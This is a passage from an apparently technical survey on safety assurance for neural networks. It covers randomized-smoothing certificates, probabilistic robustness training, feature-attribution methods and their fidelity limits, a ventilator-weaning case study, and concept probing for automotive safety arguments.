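The answer of $g$ then stays the same for every disturbance with an $L_2$ norm smaller than $R$. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

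If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound comes from the zero-failure calculation with 0.001 in place of 0.05:

$$\underline{p} = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993, \qquad R \approx 3.8\,\sigma$$

This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify. A million samples that all agree would raise it only to about $4.35\,\sigma$. If 80,000 of the 100,000 samples agree, $\underline{p}$ is about 0.796 and the radius is $0.83\,\sigma$.

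The conversion assumes the worst case for $f$. An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The shift does the most damage if all of the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the shift. Given $\underline{p}$, this boundary is $\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$ noise levels from the image. $f$ still gives the original label to more than half of the copies until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, so $g$ does not change its answer before then. The argument does not depend on the design of $f$, so the method works for very large networks. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about $f$.

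They trained networks on noisy photographs and tested the smoothed classifiers on ImageNet. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed classifier labelled 67 percent of the photographs correctly, and 49 percent correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. More noise allows larger radii but makes the photographs harder to recognise. With $\sigma = 1$, accuracy fell to 44 percent, and only 12 percent of the photographs had a correct label with a certified radius of at least 3. An $L_2$ radius of 0.5 allows one pixel value to change by half its range, but if the change is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, each value can move by only a third of one grey level.

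The certificate covers the smoothed classifier $g$, not the original network $f$. If a developer certifies $g$ and then installs $f$ because it is faster, the safety case has no evidence about the installed system. Running $g$ means running $f$ on many noisy copies of each image. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image, which would be too slow for a car camera that takes 30 images a second, although newer hardware would be faster.

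With so few copies, the vote is sometimes too close to settle on a label, and the program returns none. This happened for 12 percent of photographs with 100 copies and 1 percent with 10,000. An attacker can make it happen more often, even with a disturbance smaller than the certified radius, so the safety case has to cover what the system does when it gets no label. The 99.9 percent confidence applies to each certificate separately, so among 10,000 certificates, up to ten could be expected to be false.

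Smoothing uses random noise to certify a radius within which no disturbance changes the answer. Zhao (2025) points out in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that it therefore does not measure probabilistic robustness.

### Which training methods help

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods using 229 networks and seven image datasets. Some of the methods are versions of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Others aim directly at probabilistic robustness. The simplest of these adds random noise to each training image. Another draws 20 random disturbances per image and concentrates on those that cause the largest losses. A hybrid method runs several attacks on each image and picks the adversarial example with the widest region of errors around it.

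The table shows results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the probabilistic robustness under uniform noise, averaged over the test images.

| Training | Accuracy without disturbance | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Noise radius 0.03 | Noise radius 0.12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
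| worst of 20 disturbances | 89.91% | 0% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| hybrid | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% |

Adversarial training usually improved both worst-case and probabilistic robustness. The methods based on random disturbances kept more of the ordinary accuracy but had no worst-case robustness against AutoAttack. The hybrid did well on every measure but took about five times as long to train as PGD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at probabilistic robustness, because adversarial training already provides it.

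That conclusion depends on the scores leaving out every image the network got wrong before any noise was added. A safety case has to count those errors too. Multiplying each score by the network's accuracy without noise gives the share of all test images the network gets right both before and after the noise. At radius 0.03, this share is 93.3 percent for the network trained on random noise, 92.6 percent for the ordinarily trained one and 83.5 percent for the adversarially trained one. At radius 0.12, adversarial training does better than noise training, with 79.5 percent against 66.4 percent. But for the largest network in the benchmark, a vision transformer with 307 million parameters, noise training does better even at this radius, with 89.1 percent against 85.6 percent. Adversarial training could therefore be the worse choice for a system that faces mild noise and no attackers.

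Adversarial training makes a network's score less sensitive to the type of noise, which helps when engineers are unsure which noise distribution is right. When Zhang and colleagues replaced uniform noise of radius 0.12 with Laplace noise, which has more large disturbances, the ordinary network's score fell from 47.07 to 29.79 percent, while the adversarially trained network's fell only from 94.85 to 91.29 percent.

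The benchmark uses only 100 random disturbances per image. That is plenty for an average over thousands of images but gives only a rough error rate for any single image, since 100 tests without an error only show that the rate is below about 3 percent. The benchmark also reports the share of images with an error rate of at most 1 percent, but 100 tests are too few to measure this reliably, because an image with a true error rate of 2 percent would pass about 40 percent of the time.

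In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) describe a specialised training method that generates adversarial examples and weights them in proportion to $e^{-cL}$, where $L$ is the loss and $c$ a constant. Rare worst cases therefore influence training less. They report that this consistently improves probabilistic robustness.

### A proposed certificate for regulators

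A measured error rate can be used to decide whether a system may go into service only if someone has set an acceptable rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that, before any testing begins, a public authority set a maximum failure probability and define the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer would then test the network with two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, and the system would get a certificate if the upper bound on its failure rate was within the limit. The tools need only the network's outputs, so an outside assessor could repeat the test without seeing the weights. The certificate would cover random disturbances within the stated range, but not deliberate attacks or unfamiliar kinds of input.

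RoMA estimates the failure rate around a single input. It randomly disturbs the input many times and each time records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong label. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after rescaling, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a score would cross a chosen threshold. For example, if the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold of 0.50 is six standard deviations above the average, which gives a failure rate of about one in a billion. But a sample of a few thousand scores would probably contain none above 0.40. The estimate therefore assumes that the bell curve continues far beyond the data, and a small pocket of errors would break this assumption without showing up in the sample.

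Levy and Perl cite comparisons with exact counts as evidence that RoMA is accurate. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it was within 1 percent of the exact answer. In a test of robustness to typing errors, it estimated 94.44 percent when the true figure was 94.61 percent, even though the scores did not follow a bell curve. An error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters when the failure rate is about 5 percent, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

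If the scores fail the bell-curve test, Levy and Perl suggest changing the range of disturbances until the scores pass. For a language model, this could mean testing substitutions of similar meaning instead of random typing errors. Users will still make typing errors, so the safety case would need other evidence about how the model handles them.

The second tool, gRoMA, averages RoMA's results over randomly chosen inputs from one category, such as images of pedestrians. It then adds a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can be from the true average. Levy and Perl's main example is a car's emergency brake, with a limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per operating hour taken from aviation. They describe how the test would treat glare, lens scratches and sensor noise, but report no measurements.

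The test could not reach that limit as described. For a margin of $10^{-9}$ at 99 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/0.01)}{2 \times (10^{-9})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

independent images. A zero-failure test would need 4.6 billion, which is still a great many pedestrians. The units also differ, because gRoMA estimates a failure rate per disturbed image and the limit is per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. The method is more realistic for limits such as one in a hundred, which might be enough for a network with a reliable backup.

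The proposal's best idea is to set the limit publicly before anyone sees the results. This would prevent a developer from choosing a limit that the network already meets, which the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 allows them to do.

### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Webb and colleagues argue that most applications can tolerate some risk, and supporters of probabilistic robustness build on this argument. Zhao considers worst-case tests often unnecessary for large networks where nobody is trying to cause a failure. A probability can also be used in a fault tree, unlike the bare fact that an adversarial example exists. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, requiring robustness to most disturbances rather than all reduces the loss of accuracy from adversarial training.

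Critics object that an attacker does not draw disturbances at random. At radius 0.03, the ordinary network in the table withstands 97.64 percent of random disturbances, but its accuracy under attack is zero. Much smaller error probabilities do not protect against an attacker either. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, Webb and colleagues treated any probability below $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, as zero. A ball of radius 0.1 around one of these images contains more than $10^{1100}$ images, so even at that probability it could contain $10^{991}$ adversarial examples, and an attacker needs only one. Webb and colleagues accept that their measure may be the wrong one when there is an effective adversary.

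The choice of measure therefore depends on whether anyone has a motive to attack, as does the choice between corruption tests and adversarial attacks. Even an attacker who guesses at random can make up for a low success rate with many attempts. If one disturbance in a million fools a face scanner that allows a million tries, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of getting in.

Robustness to natural disturbances is harder to estimate when nobody knows their distribution. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes listing every plausible distribution and using the lowest probabilistic robustness among them. The paper proves that this value lies between the worst-case robustness and the ordinary probabilistic robustness for any distribution in the set. If the set includes every possible distribution, the value equals the worst-case robustness, because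 one of those distributions always produces the most harmful disturbance.

The safety case then has to justify the set of distributions, which is easier than justifying a single one. For the two-input network with the constant 0.25, an engineer might know only that the noise in $x_2$ follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of at most 0.03. The error rate is then at most about 0.6 percent. If the engineer cannot rule out a sensor that always reads 0.08 too high, they have to assume the network is wrong every time.

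## Explanations that score input features

A feature attribution explains an output by scoring each input feature's contribution to it. For a photograph, the features are usually pixels, and the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. For a patient record, they are measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The methods below all work on a trained network and leave it unchanged.

In a safety case, explanations might support three kinds of claim:

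- The network relies on relevant features, such as the lungs in a chest X-ray.
- It does not use a known spurious feature, such as a hospital's watermark on the X-ray.
- A given error has an identified cause, such as a group of mislabelled training examples.

Robustness results cannot replace this evidence. A network that diagnoses pneumonia from the watermark might be accurate and stable on every test image, and fail only when another hospital installs it.

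### Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values

The simplest score is the gradient, which adversarial attacks also use. For an output $f$ and a feature $j$, it is

$$\text{Gradient}_j = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

This measures how fast the output changes when feature $j$ changes slightly and the others stay the same. Take the two-input network from the discussion of verification, with the constant 0.25 in its margin:

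$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.4) - 0.25$$

The label is right wherever $m$ is positive. At the input (1.0, 0.5), $m$ is 0.15 and the gradient is (0, −2). A small rise in $x_1$ adds the same amount to both units, so the two effects cancel.

On a larger scale $x_1$ does matter, because setting it to 0 would make the label wrong. Integrated gradients captures this by comparing the input with a baseline $b$, such as an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from $b$ to $x$ and multiplies by the distance each feature has moved:

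$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

With the baseline (0, 0), the second unit stays inactive for the first 14/15 of the line. The gradient is (1, −1) on that part and (0, −2) on the rest, so it averages 0.93 for $x_1$ and −1.07 for $x_2$. Multiplying these averages by the distances 1.0 and 0.5 gives scores of 0.93 and −0.53.

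Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The members here are the $n$ features in a set $N$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ have their actual values. A feature's score is the average change in $v$ when it joins, over every order in which the features could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

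For the two-input network, let an absent feature equal 0. The margin is then −0.25 with neither feature present, 0.75 with only $x_1$, −0.25 with only $x_2$, and 0.15 with both. There are only two possible orders:

| Order | Change when $x_1$ joins | Change when $x_2$ joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1.0 | 0.15 − 0.75 = −0.6 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 0.15 − (−0.25) = 0.4 | −0.25 − (−0.25) = 0 |
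| Average (Shapley value) | 0.7 | −0.3 |

The Shapley values and the integrated gradients scores each add up to 0.40, the difference between the margin at the input and the margin at the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness.

The gradient ranks $x_2$ first, while the other two methods rank $x_1$ first. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The statement "the network relies mainly on $x_1$" is therefore too vague for a safety case until someone specifies which changes to $x_1$ it covers.

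With 25 features, the Shapley formula requires computing $v$ for about 34 million subsets, so SHAP, the usual software for this, uses approximations. SHAP defines $v(S)$ as the average output when the features outside $S$ vary as they do in the data.

### Weaning patients from a ventilator

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) bases part of a safety argument on explanations. The argument is for a neural network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a mechanical ventilator in the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but the patient risks complications such as pneumonia if they wait too long, so the safety requirement is that the prediction is timely.

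The data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and each patient has 25 features. The network had an AUC of 0.923, which is the chance that it ranks a random patient who is ready above a random patient who is not. Logistic regression scored 0.827 and a decision tree 0.808. People can often read those simpler models directly, so the argument has to justify choosing a network that needs separate explanations, and its justification is the network's higher AUC.

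Jia and colleagues also had to decide whether to train on patients whose weaning had failed, meaning that doctors had to put the tube back within 48 hours. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The patient needed to stay on the ventilator, and only the network trained without the failures predicted this. To find out why, they used influence functions, which score training examples instead of input features:

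$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

$L$ is the loss, the gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means giving training patient $z$ more weight would worsen the prediction for the test patient. Three of the 15 most harmful training patients were failed weanings, so Jia and colleagues left this group out. In the safety argument, the result supports the claim that the choice of trained network respects the safety requirement.

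This is thin evidence for the cause of an error. It rests on one test patient, chosen because the network trained on weaning failures got that patient's prediction wrong, so some harmful influence from those failures was likely from the start. Clinicians don't know in advance whose weaning will fail, so the safety case also needs to report how well the network does on such patients.

The evidence for the claim about relevant features came from DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's value with its value on a reference input, here the minimum of every feature, and traces the differences back to the inputs. The features with the highest average scores over the dataset were the patient's level of sedation, the fraction of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. The ranking agreed well with clinicians' judgement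 and a published weaning checklist. This supports a claim that the network has learned a valid clinical association.

The ventilator's mode deserves more suspicion than the other four features. Clinicians choose the mode, and some modes are unsuitable for a patient who is starting to breathe alone. If clinicians change the mode once they have decided to wean a patient, the network's predictions may partly reflect that decision instead of the patient's condition. A high score for the mode is consistent with both.

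To assess robustness, Jia and colleagues used counterfactual examples, which are altered inputs that change the network's prediction. The network predicted that a 78-year-old woman should stay on the ventilator, and a program found three counterfactual examples for her, each changing at least five features. All three included a successful breathing trial, a different ventilator mode and a lower airway pressure. They also slightly lowered a measure of her blood oxygen, which a clinician could query because it is not an obvious sign of recovery. Jia and colleagues count the five changes as evidence of robustness for this patient, but leave the general robustness claim undeveloped because one patient is not enough. Even for her, the search may have missed a smaller change, as an adversarial attack also can.

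They conclude that explanations are a valuable part of the safety case but cannot assure safety alone, and that clinical trials will often be necessary. Another gap in the argument is fidelity, or how well an explanation matches what the network computes. The claims about clinical association and robustness each depend on a subclaim that the choice of explanation method was reasonable. General reasons support this subclaim, such as DeepLIFT's ability to handle abrupt changes in the gradient, but no test shows that DeepLIFT's scores are right for this network.

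### Testing whether the scores match the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a simple test of fidelity in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recalculated the saliency maps. Randomizing every layer destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot show what the network learned.

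Maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which makes a coarse heat map from gradients at the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, barely changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no neural network. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

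With random weights, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but the correlation between its scores and the original ones fell to zero when the comparison included their signs. With a black baseline, the method multiplies the average gradient by each pixel's brightness, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is. A clinician could easily mistake the outline of a lung in such a map for evidence that the network has learned to examine lungs.

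*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound these comparisons. It describes custom tasks on which guided backpropagation does as well as plain gradients in a modified test. Developers should therefore run the test on their own network and images instead of relying on a published list of good methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to networks that locate and label objects. Passing is a minimum requirement, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass.

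A more demanding test is to remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls. The result depends on what replaces them. In the two-input network, replacing $x_1$ with 0 lowers the margin from 0.15 to −0.25, while replacing $x_2$ with 0 raises it to 0.75. Integrated gradients, which ranks $x_1$ first, therefore does better than the gradient. But if the replacement is 0.1 above the original value, changing $x_1$ has no effect and changing $x_2$ makes the label wrong, so the gradient does better. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings of attribution methods in such tests are highly sensitive to the choice of replacement.

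Fidelity can also be measured in other ways, which are not equivalent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that one measure checks whether the scores add up to the change in output, which any method with completeness passes automatically. A safety case should use the measure closest to its claim. If the claim is that a watermark has no effect, the test should replace the watermark with whatever would be there without it.

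*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. The scores correlated only weakly with the size of the effects (about 0.26 to 0.28) and had no reliable correlation with their direction.

### When methods disagree

Developers often calculate several attributions and hope they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use these tools, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The paper then compares six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words.

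For photographs, agreement between methods depended on the size of the features they scored. SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input) scored large patches of the image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001. This is a good reason to report scores for regions that a person can recognise, such as a lung or a traffic sign.

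Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as the two-input network shows. Disagreement becomes a problem when people choose between explanations without a good reason. Krishna and colleagues showed users pairs of conflicting explanations, and in 86 percent of responses the users either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. A developer could likewise try six methods and put only the most reassuring map in the safety case. An assessor should therefore ask the developer to fix the method in advance or report all the results.

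*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. This would make the explanations less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, so the explanations would still need a fidelity test.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods cannot be relied on for certain questions. Suppose someone wants to know how a network behaves when one feature varies within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, for example whether the output rises or falls. They look at the feature's score and apply some rule to decide. The theorem states that no such rule is guaranteed to do better than random guessing:

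$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

In this example, sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of answering "falls" when the output falls, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of answering "rises" when it rises. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The method has completeness, and also linearity. Linearity means that if the network just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.
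- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the range in question. An all-black image normally does.
- The network could combine any behaviour inside the range with a simple piecewise linear shape outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

A network with a single input shows why the theorem holds. Completeness requires the score to equal $f(x) - f(b)$. If the output is 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input, the score is 0.5, whether the output near the input is rising, falling or flat. In the two-input network, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give $x_1$ the higher score, yet changing $x_1$ to any value between 0.9 and 1.1 leaves the margin at exactly 0.15.

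The guarantee has to hold for every possible network, but training might produce only well-behaved ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the effect and whether it was large. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

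The image result matters less for safety cases than the results for tabular data, because the image test varied single pixels and few safety claims depend on one pixel. Features in tabular data are things like a patient's measurements, which a safety claim could depend on. The tabular results are therefore a strong reason not to use SHAP or integrated gradients as the only evidence that a small change in a feature has no effect.

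The theorem does not rule out answering such questions by other means. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network many times with the feature changed. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect with over 90 percent probability and never give a false alarm. Here an effect means a change of more than 1 percent in the output when the pixels change by up to 5 percent, and the calculation assumes that the output never changes faster than the input. In many networks the output can change faster, so more runs would be needed. Even so, direct testing is better evidence than an attribution for the claim that a network ignores a known spurious feature. Attributions are more useful for finding suspicious features.

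### Explanations with a guarantee

Logic-based explanations replace scores with a set of features that is enough to fix the output. Let $\Omega$ be a set of allowed inputs around $x$, such as a norm ball. A set of features $X$ explains the label if

$$\text{for every } x' \in \Omega:\quad x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in X \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

where $f$ returns the label. The explanation is minimal if removing any feature from $X$ breaks the guarantee. In the ball of radius 0.1 around (1.0, 0.5), the two-input network's only minimal explanation is $x_2$. Holding $x_2$ at 0.5 keeps the margin at 0.15 whatever $x_1$ does, but holding $x_1$ at 1.0 still allows an error at $x_2 = 0.6$.

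Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use this definition to criticise SHAP. In one of their examples, two features can each be 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it is 1.5 if $x_2 = 1$ and −0.5 if $x_2 = 0$. At the input (1, 1), fixing $x_1$ guarantees the output, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. With all inputs equally likely, the average output is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with $x_1$ fixed, 1.25 with $x_2$ fixed and 1 with both fixed. The SHAP scores are therefore

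$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1.25) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

The only relevant feature, $x_1$, scores zero. The calculation is correct, because learning that $x_2 = 1$ does raise the expected output when $x_1$ is unknown. But it would be wrong to conclude from a zero score that a feature does not matter. Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but basing $v$ on logical explanations. For example, $v(S)$ could be 1 if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the output and 0 otherwise, which gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.

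Finding logical explanations takes a verifier, and the obvious method frees one pixel at a time and calls the verifier at each step. It cannot simply free every pixel that passes on its own, since two pixels may be harmless separately and change the label together. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, speed this up with bound propagation. For the two-input network, the linear bound is now

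$$m \ge 0.25\,x_1 - 1.75\,x_2 + 0.725$$

It equals 0.10 at the centre of the ball. Moving $x_1$ by 0.1 can lower it by at most 0.025, and moving $x_2$ by 0.1 can lower it by at most 0.175. The method can therefore free $x_1$ but not $x_2$. With hundreds of pixels, FAME looks for the largest group whose combined worst case stays within the margin, and frees the whole group. FAME produced the first such explanations for a residual network on CIFAR-10. Because the bound is pessimistic, the explanation may include unnecessary pixels. FAME then uses adversarial attacks and, if necessary, an exact verifier to measure how many pixels are unnecessary.

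If the verifier is correct, fidelity is no longer in doubt. A verifier can also address the watermark claim directly, by proving that the label stays the same for all values of the watermark's pixels when the rest of the image is fixed, which means the label does not depend on the watermark in that image. The guarantee covers only one image and one set of disturbances, and a person has to judge whether the remaining pixels are a medically sensible basis for the label.

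### Small disturbances that change the explanation

An explanation can change a lot when the output hardly changes. In the two-input network, moving $x_1$ from 0.91 to 0.89 with $x_2$ at 0.5 lowers the margin from 0.15 to 0.14, but the gradient jumps from (0, −2) to (1, −1). The integrated gradients score for $x_1$ falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. Integrated gradients averages gradients over a long path, which makes it more stable but less informative about what the network does near the input.

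*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measures two ways in which a disturbance can mislead users of an explanation. The label may stay correct while the explanation changes, or become wrong while the explanation stays much the same. The second is more dangerous when a person is supposed to catch the network's mistakes, because a familiar heat map can make a wrong label, such as a misdiagnosis, look convincing.

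They compare two explanations by the correlation between their scores, and count a correlation below 0.4 as different and above 0.6 as the same. The worst-case measure is the most misleading explanation that a search can find in the norm ball. The search is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful of 1,000 disturbed images. The probabilistic measure is the chance that a random disturbance misleads:

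$$P_F(x) = \int_{B(x,r)} \mathbf{1}\{x' \in F\}\; q(x')\, dx'$$

$B(x,r)$ is the ball, $q$ is the distribution of disturbances, and $F$ is the set of inputs that mislead in one of the two ways. Huang and colleagues estimate this probability with subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting. On handwritten digits, subset simulation needed 15,000 samples to estimate a probability as well as plain random testing would with about 11 million.

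The table shows their averages over 100 images from each dataset, using geometric averages for the probabilities. CelebA contains photographs of faces. In the first two columns of results, the label stays correct, so a higher correlation and a lower probability are better. In the last column, the label is wrong, so a lower correlation is better.

| Images | Training | Lowest correlation found, label correct | Probability of a different explanation, label correct | Highest correlation found, label wrong |
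| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | ordinary | 0.06 | 2 in 100 | 0.93 |
| Digits | adversarial | 0.21 | 4 in 10 trillion | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.02 | 8 in a billion | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 0.25 | below the cutoff | 0.80 |
| CelebA | ordinary | 0.08 | 4 in 10 billion | 0.86 |
| CelebA | adversarial | 0.55 | below the cutoff | 0.81 |

Adversarial training made explanations much more stable but, as usual, reduced accuracy. It helped far less with the second problem, since the search could still find misclassified images on CIFAR-10 and CelebA whose explanations closely matched those of the original images. Random noise almost never produces such images, so they matter mainly when someone may be trying to deceive both the network and its supervisor.

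No explanation method was best in both cases. On the digits, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were the most stable when the label stayed correct, while guided backpropagation did badly. When the label changed, all the methods did about equally poorly, though layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, did slightly better.

An unstable explanation can also be an accurate description of an unstable network. Both gradients in the two-input example are exactly right, and the jump between them comes from the network. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that existing tests largely ignore differences in the network's outputs and so attribute the network's weaknesses to the explanation method. They propose a stricter definition of similar inputs and a measure meant to isolate the method's faults. The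 distinction matters for a safety case because developers can replace a faulty explanation method but may need to retrain a faulty network.

### What an attribution needs before it counts as evidence

Suppose a second hospital wants to use the ranking from the ventilation study to support the claim that the network relies on clinically relevant features. This claim needs at least four side-claims. Ward and Habli's interpretability pattern would place them under its claims about method, context and format.

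The first is fidelity. Developers could vary the sedation level, the oxygen fraction and the other high-scoring features across realistic ranges, and check that the predictions respond as the scores suggest. They should also vary some low-scoring features, because a score that is wrongly zero could hide the model's reliance on a spurious feature.

The explanations must also be stable under measurement noise and after retraining. Retraining is a particular problem when features overlap, as systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure do in this network, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of such features can be both stable and faithful to a single model, and finds that the top feature changes in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Reporting one combined score for blood pressure would avoid much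 of this instability. Jia and colleagues also advise generating new explanations whenever the network changes.

The explained cases must cover the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues define a measure for this, the probability that an explanation agrees with a human's:

$$I = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{\text{the explanation of } x \text{ agrees with a human's}\}\; \mathrm{Op}(x)$$

Like the pmi, $I$ depends on the operational profile, so it may differ between two hospitals that use the same network. To show with 95 percent confidence that $I$ is at least 0.99, clinicians would have to examine 299 randomly chosen patients and agree every time. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining such observations with proofs that explanations stay stable within norm balls.

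However, an explanation can agree with a human's without being faithful to the network. A method that always highlighted the lungs would score well on this measure even if the network used only the watermark. An overall score can also miss a rare problem. If 2 percent of X-rays have a watermark, a random sample of 100 has a 13 percent chance of containing none, so testers should deliberately include some watermarked X-rays.

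Finally, the person who reads the explanation must be able to judge it. Krishna and colleagues cite research in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. Developers can test readers' judgement directly by training one network normally and another to depend on a planted watermark, then checking whether clinicians can identify the faulty one from its explanations.

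## Explanations of a network's internal workings

A feature attribution links a network's output to its input but leaves out what happens in between. Other methods examine the values inside the network and can support a claim about how it produces its output. Such a claim can hold for inputs that nobody has tested. For example, if a traffic-sign network recognises speed limits by detecting digits, it will probably also read a sign at an untested angle. If it relies on the grey post below the sign, no number of successful tests on signs with posts will show what it does with a sign on a gantry.

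Internal evidence could also help engineers trace safety requirements to their implementation. In the seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), Markus Borg of the Swedish research institute RISE asks how far this trace should go when it reaches a neural network. It could stop at the software library, the network's architecture or its weights, or continue to individual training examples. If engineers knew what a particular part of the network does, they could trace the requirement to that part.

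### Concepts inside a network

A concept is a feature with a human name, such as "leg" in a pedestrian detector. To look for it, researchers run the network on images with and without legs and record the values $h(x)$ in one hidden layer. They then train a simple linear classifier on those values, which gives a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$w \cdot h(x) + b > 0 \quad \text{when image } x \text{ contains the concept}$$

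If this classifier is accurate on new images, the layer contains information about legs.

Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, build this into a safety argument for cars under ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Their argument, drawn in GSN, includes the goal that systematic faults in the network are unlikely. Three goals support it: the network performs safely on a representative test set, is robust, and uses the correct concepts and relations. The third goal requires evidence that the network uses the essential concepts and applies sensible reasoning to them. Schwalbe and Schels consider this goal necessary because the space of possible images is too complex for testing alone.

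They also propose training a network to output chosen concepts alongside its answer. A verifier could then check whether the network follows rules that connect the concepts, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian", and developers could retrain the network on the violations.

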